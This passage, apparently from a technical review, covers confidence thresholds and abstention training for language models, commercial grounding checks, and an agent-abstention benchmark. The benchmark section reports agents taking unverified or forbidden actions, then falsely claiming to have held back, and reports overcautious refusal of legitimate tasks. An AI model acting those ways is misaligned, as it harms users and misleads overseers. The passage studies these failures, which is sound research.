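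The repaired method, SC-LEC, needs two separate sets of labels. It uses the first to certify a cautious cut-off and the second to lower that cut-off, which adds a limited number of answers. The cautious cut-off produces fewer errors than the limit allows, and this margin must cover the worst case, in which every added answer is wrong. The table compares the methods at a 20% limit, listing coverage and then selective risk.

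| Questions and model | LEC | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 39.2%, 19.9% | 23.3%, 9.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

The valid guarantee substantially reduces coverage here. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B was already within the error limit when it answered everything, yet SC-LEC withheld more than a fifth of its answers. Starting from the least cautious certified cut-off raised coverage to almost 100%. Learn then Test, an established method that uses statistical tests to assess candidate cut-offs, answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee also applies to the particular cut-off chosen, whereas SC-LEC's is an average over samples. For most operators, a confidence bound with a proper correction therefore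 looks like the better choice. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) proposes a lighter method, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

A limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate of the answers shown, while the penalty rule applies to each answer, so the two can differ even when their numbers seem to match. A penalty of L = 4 gives a threshold of 0.8, meaning an answer should be shown only if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. On CommonsenseQA, SC-LEC's second step added 10.3 answers per 100 questions for Qwen2.5-32B, and 2.4 of those were wrong. The limit allows this 23% error rate because the other answers were more accurate. Under a penalty of 4, however, the 7.9 correct additions gain 7.9 points and the 2.4 wrong ones lose 9.6, a net loss of 1.7 points per 100 questions. An operator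 who knows the penalty should therefore check the error rate of answers near the cut-off as well as the average.

### When no useful cut-off exists

A model that is often wrong has to abstain often, however good its confidence score. If it gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the limit on selective risk is α, Kotte shows that it must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. This is the best case, in which every withheld answer is wrong. For the earlier model with 40 wrong answers in 100, a 10% limit requires at least 33 abstentions. The example guardrail needed 50, because its score was imperfect.

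Kotte tested six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on question answering, classification and data extraction. On Natural Questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so limiting errors to 10% of the answers given would require withholding at least 78% of answers. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, the most successful of three bounds certified only 80 at strict limits. Even at a 40% limit, Kotte could certify only 13% of the question-answering combinations. Combining several confidence scores improved the ranking slightly but didn't increase the number of combinations certified.

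Coverage can collapse because a model makes many errors, even when its confidence score is not weak. Wang, Ye and colleagues found similar AUROC values on TriviaQA (0.79 to 0.84) and CommonsenseQA (0.80 to 0.85), but coverage was far lower on TriviaQA. The models made more errors there, which left little room below the error limit. A better model, more labels or a looser limit can raise coverage.

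### Wrong labels and rare groups

A guarantee covers only what the grading method counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou accept a TriviaQA answer if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is high enough, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 12.5% of all questions. In the test by Wang, Ye and colleagues, the same model was wrong about 20% of the time even on the third of questions where it was most confident. Dong and Shinnou's more lenient grading is a plausible explanation for the difference, though differences in prompting may contribute.

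To account for mistakes by their automatic grader, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared it with human judgements on 100 Temporal Sequences answers and found four mistakes. The conformal formula turns this into an allowance of (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5 percentage points. A 5% limit on measured errors therefore guarantees only that true errors stay within 10%.

The average error rate can also be low when one group of questions has many errors. Suppose 20 of the 300 accepted answers in the earlier example concern drug doses, and 6 of the 12 errors are among them. The error rate is 4% overall but 30% for doses. A separate cut-off for each group would fix this, but a 5% limit for doses would require at least 59 accepted answers about doses, all correct. Angelopoulos extends the conformal approach to overlapping groups, and demonstrates it on predictions of reoffending by race and sex, not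 on abstention.

### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Moon's cut-offs failed when they were set on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA. Kotte found the same problem when a cut-off set on one dataset was applied to another where the model's error rate was above the limit. Selective risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such cases.

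Kotte also tried a rule that adjusts the cut-off after each answer, and it failed in the same 14 cases. As printed, the rule lowers the cut-off when errors are too frequent, which would show more answers, so we can't tell from this test whether adaptive cut-offs help. A monitor that keeps checking the error rate did better. It certified none of the 16 transfers and still showed 65% to 97% of answers on data where the limit was achievable. But it needs the correct label for every question, which few deployed products have.

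In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to choose thresholds for giving one answer, several possible answers or none. They report meeting a 90% coverage target, but they count an output as covered if it includes the right answer or if it is an abstention that avoids a wrong guess, so fewer than 90% of single answers may be right. They also score each choice of thresholds on the test set during training, so the results don't show how the method would perform on new questions.

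*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a sounder basis for abstention when use changes over time. Its method updates the abstention rule from feedback as questions arrive, with a proven bound on selective risk over the whole sequence. The bound exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the excess takes four times as many questions. Early users therefore get the weakest protection, and the method depends on feedback that reliably identifies wrong answers.

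## A threshold on a fixed model compared with training to abstain

The guardrails described so far don't change the answering model's weights, whereas abstention training does, so that the model learns when to say "I don't know". To measure what an operator gives up by not retraining, Zhang and colleagues compared enforced thresholds with three training methods, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA).

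R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on written examples. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each example contains the reference answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the original model got the question right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model samples several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so L = 1. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model is right, wrong or unsure on each question.

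### Comparing at the same coverage

A trained model answers the share of questions it has learned to answer, and studies of training usually report results only at that share. This is misleading because, as with the earlier example of one model that answers 5% of questions and another that answers 80%, readers can't tell from the overall scores which model is better at choosing what to withhold.

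In the results of Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer wrong answers after R-Tuning than after TruthRL, but only because it answered fewer questions. Averaged over four question sets without supporting documents, the R-Tuning model answered 21% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong, or 11.3% of all questions. The TruthRL model answered 31.5% and got 41% of those wrong, or 12.9% of all questions.

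Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded each trained model's coverage, then set a threshold on the original model so that it answered the same number of questions. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Training method | Trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe |
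|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% |

Adding a threshold to an unchanged model beat two of the three training methods by a wide margin. It did 4.4 points worse than TruthRL, or about four more wrong answers in every 100 shown.

The result for UCPO may understate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight, and they warn that their reward adjustment becomes noisy with few samples.

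### Better answers or better abstentions

Training can lower selective risk in two ways: the model can get more questions right, or it can choose better which ones to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Let A be the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of answers shown, and D the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Then

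selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

A threshold on a fixed model doesn't change any answers, so A is 0. A trained model gives no answer when it abstains, so D is based on the original model's answer to the same question.

The next table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where TruthRL's coverage was 72.7%. The counts are per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages. The original model gets 39.8 wrong, and each method withholds 27.3 answers.

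| Method | Errors withheld | Net errors corrected | Errors shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 11.9 | 0 | 27.8 | 38.3% |
| P(True) | 20.6 | 0 | 19.2 | 26.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 23.7 | 0 | 16.1 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 23.5 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 16.2% |

Semantic entropy withholds slightly more wrong answers than TruthRL, but TruthRL ends up with fewer errors because it also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

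The averages over all nine combinations show the same pattern. Of the withheld answers, 59.5% were wrong with token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average A of 5.1 percentage points.

The formula implies that the original models were wrong on about 55% of questions on average, so withholding answers at random would score 55%. Withholding them by token probability scored barely better. The models in this test reasoned step by step before answering, and a model that has reasoned its way to an answer will probably give it high probability whether or not it is right. Asaria and colleagues, who found token probability much more useful, had turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

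### Training for accuracy and keeping the threshold

If training helps mainly by improving the answers, it doesn't need to teach abstention. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), first trains the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It then applies a threshold to the trained model's answers.

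Results from Wei and colleagues suggest why this could work. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on one question set with search results in the prompt. Before training, it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. After training for accuracy alone, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly. After TruthRL, which rewards abstention, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly. Rewarding abstention therefore led to somewhat fewer correct answers than accuracy training, but about half as many wrong ones.

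Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. At matched coverage, the trained model with a threshold had lower selective risk than the original model with the same kind of threshold in 81 of 90 comparisons. With a probe as the confidence score, TAPS's average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's.

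TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is less consistent than the other two. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, and the average gain came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, on which TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

TAPS requires training because its first stage changes the model's weights. An operator who can't train a model could instead switch to a more accurate one, which should bring a similar benefit, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

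On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy training also often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe held up better, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model. A guardrail's threshold may therefore stop working after a provider updates the model, even if the new version is more accurate.

### Where training for one penalty wins

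The case for training a model to abstain is strongest at high penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues proposed Reinforced Hesitation after their penalty sweep. The method trains a separate model for each penalty, using rewards of 1, 0 and −L. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics and compared it with an enforced threshold on stated confidence.

| L | Threshold: correct, wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: correct, wrong | Gain in points per question |
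|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7%, 11.3% | 88.5%, 11.4% | −0.003 |
| 1 | 87.3%, 7.4% | 87.6%, 6.3% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 80.9%, 5.8% | 85.8%, 6.1% | 0.044 |
| 5 | 80.9%, 5.8% | 81.8%, 5.2% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 42.7%, 2.6% | 62.9%, 2.8% | 0.186 |

At L = 10, the specialised model answers far more questions and has a lower selective risk (about 4% compared with 6%), so it is clearly better even though coverage is not matched.

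However, the model behind the threshold was also trained, with rewards for correct answers and accurate stated confidence. A fixed model with untrained confidence might do worse. On the other hand, Mohamadi and colleagues didn't recalibrate the stated confidence. At L = 10, the looser cut-off for L = 5 would have earned 0.809 − 10 × 0.058 = 0.23 points per question instead of 0.17. Choosing the cut-off on labelled answers would have closed about a third of the gap.

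A model trained to abstain also answers or abstains in a single call, while semantic entropy took ten extra samples per question in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. This advantage is smaller over a probe, which adds almost no computation. Anyone who trains an open model can also read the activations that a probe needs.

Training a model to abstain does not always require correctness labels. Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned models to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where the models' token probability had been lowest. At roughly matched coverage, they found no detectable difference from training with correctness labels on any of six models. Like token probability itself, the trained models miss confident errors.

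### Answer rates that training fixes

An operator can move an enforced threshold at any time. Changing how often a trained model abstains usually requires training another model, and the rate may still not change as intended. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen.

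In a finer sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage fell sharply at −0.9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 0.05, and higher rewards changed it little.

Adding an outside threshold to a TruthRL model can lower its coverage but not raise it, because the model gives no candidate answer to a question it has already declined. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but tended to do worse than TAPS near the coverage TruthRL has without the threshold.

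Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all error penalties by stating the penalty, L, in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between L = 0 and L = 10, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. Training for the wrong penalty also lowered the score. At L = 10, the model trained for L = 1 earned 0.23 points per question, compared with 0.39 for the model trained for L = 10.

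They also ran the specialists in sequence, starting with the most cautious model and passing each question a model abstained on to the next. Stopping after two models gave 82.6% correct and 5.4% wrong answers. Using all five gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 calls per question. The sequence lets an operator choose from five settings but requires training and storing five models.

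### Collapse into constant abstention

Training can also make a model abstain on every question. Zeng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, which already solved most of the problems, almost never used the option. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved about a fifth, learned to abstain on every problem when the reward was at least half that of a correct answer. In Reinforced Hesitation, an error penalty of 20 likewise made a model always abstain on logic puzzles.

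Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even on questions that the model can answer. Let P be the model's probability of answering, v the logarithm of its odds P/(1 − P), and q the chance that its answer is right. The training signal that moves v is

P(1 − P) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)].

The term (1 + L)q − L is the expected score from answering. The last term is an anchor of strength β, meant to keep the model near its starting value v₀. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but about 0.008 at P = 0.008. Both terms therefore have almost no effect once the model rarely answers.

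If answering every question loses points on average, hard questions initially cause training to lower P. P also falls on easy questions because they share the same network. The average reward rises towards 0 as P falls, which makes the collapse look like an improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as fast and stayed low for about 6,000 steps before recovering on many questions.

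This is strong evidence that collapse can occur, but weaker evidence that it is common. Che and colleagues chose a training mix on which answering everything loses points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They suggest that TruthRL may avoid collapse because answering everything doesn't lose points on its training data. That can't be the full explanation, since the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on about 80% of PopQA questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and TruthRL still answered 20% of them.

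The training algorithm can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. TruthRL uses GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same question. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, a correct answer gets a rescaled reward of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty L is 1 or 9. With L = 9, the model then learns a confidence threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

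Che and colleagues' proposed fix is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only when the model is in use. The reward for correctness has to outweigh the reward for accurate confidence. On the confidence reward alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so the fix remains untested for confidence stated in words.

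## Where these guardrails have been used and tested

Cloud providers sell evidence checks that an operator can add to a language model without changing it, and the bank Capital One uses a confidence threshold in a tool for its support staff. Researchers have also tested filters for harmful content and prompts that tell agents when not to act. None of the studies below measures in live use how many errors a guardrail stopped or how many correct answers it withheld.

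### Commercial grounding checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a contextual grounding check in Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check uses a source text and the user's question to give the model's answer two scores: grounding, which measures whether the source supports the answer, and relevance, which measures whether the answer addresses the question.

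In one example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. Hintsanen's word-overlap measure would miss the error in the first answer.

The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If either score is below its threshold, Bedrock blocks the answer and shows the user a message the customer wrote in advance. The customer can also have the check report low scores without blocking anything, to count how many answers a threshold would block before turning it on. If the answer appears on screen as the model generates it, the user may see an irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

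The check comes in two versions. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so it probably blocks some correct answers. Standard tolerates both, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational uses. The same answer can get different scores in the two versions, so AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. If a customer updates a Standard guardrail without naming the version, it reverts to Classic, so an unrelated edit can change which answers get through.

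A threshold of 0.7 would correspond to an error penalty L of 2.3 if the score were the probability that the answer is correct. AWS doesn't describe the score that way, so a customer who has chosen a penalty has to label a sample of answers and test different cut-offs on it to find the best one. The AWS guide gives no error or false refusal rates. It states that the check evaluates sources together, but doesn't explain what happens when they conflict.

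Google's grounding check compares an answer with up to 200 facts that the customer supplies, according to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. It lists the claims in the answer, cites the facts that support them, and returns a support score that rises with the share of supported claims. The customer also sets a citation threshold between 0 and 1, which controls how strong the support must be before the check cites a fact. The default is 0.6, according to Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec*. The customer's own code has to decide which support scores are high enough and what the user sees otherwise, because the check doesn't block answers.

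A score based on the share of supported claims can be high even when the answer contains a serious error. If an answer about a drug contains ten claims and only the dose lacks support, the score could be around 0.9. The option to score each claim separately is safer for such answers, because the customer's code can then withhold an answer if any important claim lacks support.

Microsoft trained the language model behind its groundedness detection to judge whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The check returns a yes-or-no flag, the unsupported passages, and the share of the text they make up. It can also rewrite the answer. In Microsoft's example, the check changes "SuperWidget v2.1" in the answer to "v2.2" to match the source. This keeps an otherwise useful answer that a refusal would discard. But an error in the source can carry over into the correction. Given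 the altered passage in Setiawan's test, the check could replace the singer's real name with the false one.

### A confidence threshold at Capital One

In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) tested a guardrail on a system that answers questions about procedures from Capital One's human customer support agents. The system searches about 8,500 internal documents, and Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer from the results. A small network then computes a confidence score from the model's activations across the whole answer, and code hides the answer if the score is below a threshold. Like the probes described earlier, the small network needs labelled answers.

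The labels come from real use, where agents rate answers with a thumbs up or down and experts at the bank review a sample of both kinds for correctness and completeness. Huang and colleagues write that the system is in production, but their results appear to come from these reviewed records rather than from measurements of live use. They don't disclose how many records they used, and the share of wrong answers in the sample could differ from the share in ordinary use.

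The table converts their results into counts per 100 answers. The last two columns give the total score at two penalties.

| Threshold | Correct shown | Wrong shown | Correct withheld | Points at L = 3 | Points at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.5 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 65 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 66.6 | 3.5 | 23.4 | 56 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 43.4 | 42 | 34 |

Huang and colleagues highlight the threshold of 0.5, which raises the share of correct answers among those shown from 90% to 95%. It stops about six of the ten errors but also withholds about a quarter of the correct answers. The threshold of 0.1 looks better for most purposes. It stops half of the errors and withholds only about a tenth of the correct answers, and the stricter settings do no better even at L = 9. (The published percentages are rounded, so the differences of a point in the last column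 mean nothing.)

The score is useful for ranking answers but misleading as a probability. Answers with scores below 0.1 were right about two thirds of the time, and those between 0.1 and 0.5 were right about 90% of the time, the same as the average for all answers. At L = 3, applying the threshold of 0.75 to the raw score would earn about 50 points per 100 answers, less than the 60 points earned with no guardrail. Recalibration matters here because the score is too low, whereas the usual problem is that scores are too high.

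Huang and colleagues also compared their score with Vectara's ready-made grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vectara's check | 0.59 |
| Vectara's check, fine-tuned | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities | 0.66 |
| Activations | 0.77 |

Vectara's check was barely better than chance on these records, possibly because of the type of question. An agent might ask for the payment deadline on a card that has several subtypes, and the search returns a similar document for each. An answer taken from the wrong document would be wrong but still grounded in the retrieved text. The comparison didn't include the checks from AWS, Google and Microsoft, which may do better, but the result is a good reason to test any grounding check on one's own records before relying on it.

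Huang and colleagues rejected methods that sample several answers because sampling takes too long for a live service. Their score still needs a second pass through the model, which took 206 milliseconds on average. Reading the activations halfway through the network, at layer 16 of 32, cut this to 127 milliseconds. It also raised the share of displayed answers that were correct to 97%, while withholding about the same number of correct answers.

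### Medicine and context-dependent filters

In medicine, a wrong answer can do much more harm than a withheld one, which usually means more work for a clinician. DeBonis's *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* profiles Andrea Sikora, a critical care pharmacist who studies AI at the University of Colorado Anschutz. It concludes that language models don't admit uncertainty by default, but that interventions can improve this.

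In the MedQA results described earlier, too, stating a penalty didn't make models abstain, but splitting the decision into separate calls raised their scores. MedQA is built on exam questions, while real questions are often incomplete and may have no single right answer, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how many correct outputs its staff would have to review.

*Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) reports how often its filter blocks harmless medical prompts (the false alarm rate). The filter mainly targets harmful content, such as toxic text and attempts to bypass safety rules, so the results don't show whether the medical answers that got through were correct.

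The filter runs fast checks first and passes only the unclear cases to slower ones. Keyword and pattern checks settle about 70% of queries in under a millisecond. The rest go to quick classifiers and then, if necessary, to five detectors for safety, the model's confidence, the limits of its knowledge, fit with the context, and repetition. The average delay was 43 milliseconds with this cascade and 118 milliseconds when every query went through all the detectors.

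The filter's thresholds depend on the subject and on how much the system trusts the user. The basic safety threshold is 0.8. Medicine adds 0.15 and creative writing subtracts 0.10, which gives 0.95 and 0.70. Sharma and colleagues compared this with a version that used 0.6 for everything:

| | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, creative writing | 25% | 3% |
| False alarms, medicine | 15% | 2% |
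| Unsafe prompts caught | 80% | 98% |
| Blocked prompts that were unsafe | 75% | 95% |

These are large improvements, but the rule in the paper doesn't explain them. The filter blocks a prompt if its safety score is below the threshold, so a higher threshold should block more prompts. Both adaptive safety thresholds are higher than the fixed one, so they should have produced more false alarms. The adjustment for trust or the other detectors may have outweighed this effect, but Sharma and colleagues don't say which did.

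The test may also have been small. The paper doesn't give the size of the set sorted by subject, but it reports 15 false alarms with fixed thresholds and 3 with adaptive ones. If these are raw counts, the other figures imply fewer than 60 unsafe prompts.

A separate test used 600 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic replies. In its strictest mode, the filter caught every unsafe prompt, but half of the prompts it blocked were harmless. Blocking every prompt would have produced the same result if half of the set was unsafe.

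All these tests are benchmarks that Sharma and colleagues ran offline on prepared prompts. They also use a sample of 10,000 production queries to show how many queries each stage handles, but not how many decisions were right.

### Agents that should decline to act

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or sending payments. Its mistakes can be hard to undo, and a guardrail that checks only its final message may act too late. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

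*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair has one task that the agent should complete and a near-copy with a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make it decline or ask for clarification. The agent passes only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses between the two at random can't exceed 25%.

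They tested 17 models, all released by spring 2026. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed just over 59% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and properly declined 59% of the others. The models did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs passed) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%), which is also when Hintsanen's gate failed most often.

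In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it. In one task, the agent was supposed to cancel a trip only if it could verify the traveller, but the verification tool returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled the trip without having verified the traveller.

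In another task, three models tried to send $5,000,000 from a personal account that held $4,825.33. The simulated bank declined the payment, so no money moved, and a test of the outcome alone would have missed the models' error.

In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have declined), the agent took the action or delivered the result, then claimed to have held back. Code that reads only the final message would count these runs as correct abstentions. An outside guardrail for agents therefore needs to check each consequential tool call before it runs. In the cancellation task, for example, a simple rule could block the cancellation until the verification tool returns a success.

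Liu and colleagues tested a simpler guardrail, a paragraph added to the system prompt. It instructs the agent to check that the request is clear, consistent and achievable. If it isn't, the agent should refuse or ask the user about it. The last column shows how often the agent abstained on tasks it should have completed.

| Model | Extra prompt | Completed when it should | Declined when it should | False abstentions |
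|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 44.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 43.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 79.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 40.7% |

The prompt helped the two models that acted too readily and made them better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the prompt mostly made it more so. Liu and colleagues knew the benchmark's categories when they wrote the prompt, so it may work less well on other problems.

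Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use. If an agent should decline only 5 of every 100 tasks, the extra prompt would make Claude Opus 4.7 complete about 19 fewer tasks and correctly decline 0.7 more. The prompt is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least about 27 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio is about 4. Both ratios are probably too low, because Liu and colleagues also count stopping without explanation as a failure, and that does less harm than a wrong action.

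### How people respond to wrong answers

When a guardrail lets an error through, the user may still catch it or decide not to rely on the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five controlled online experiments with 3,132 people, rather than by observing people using a product.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always reply "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was nearly always wrong on these questions. These participants decided whether to ask for advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last one.

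Some participants in the last three experiments earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These payoffs correspond to L = 1.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
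| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It also led people to get some questions wrong that they would have got right on their own, since the share of correct answers fell even though people answered more questions. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

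Money helped a little in experiment 3. It reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, and people with access to the AI declined more often and got more answers right. But they still answered only 16% of the questions correctly and, by subtraction, 76% wrongly, which works out at a loss of 6 cents per question under the payment rule. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

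Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test an AI that sometimes declined to answer, so their experiments don't show whether a guardrail would bring back people's own "I don't know" answers. People who get no answer from the AI might decline, guess or look elsewhere. The AI's advice was also wrong almost every time, so the results don't show how people treat a system that is usually right. A guardrail could even make the remaining errors more persuasive if users assume that any answer the AI gives has passed a reliable check.

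Given these experiments, it is risky to rely on users to catch wrong answers. Suppose an operator sets L = 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9, but then assumes that users will catch half of the wrong answers and that a caught error does no harm. The effective penalty falls to 4.5 and the threshold to 0.82, so the guardrail shows more doubtful answers. If users in fact accept nearly all the wrong ones, the new threshold is too low. Trained staff such as Capital One's support agents may catch more errors than people guessing about films, but an operator should measure how many they catch before lowering the threshold.
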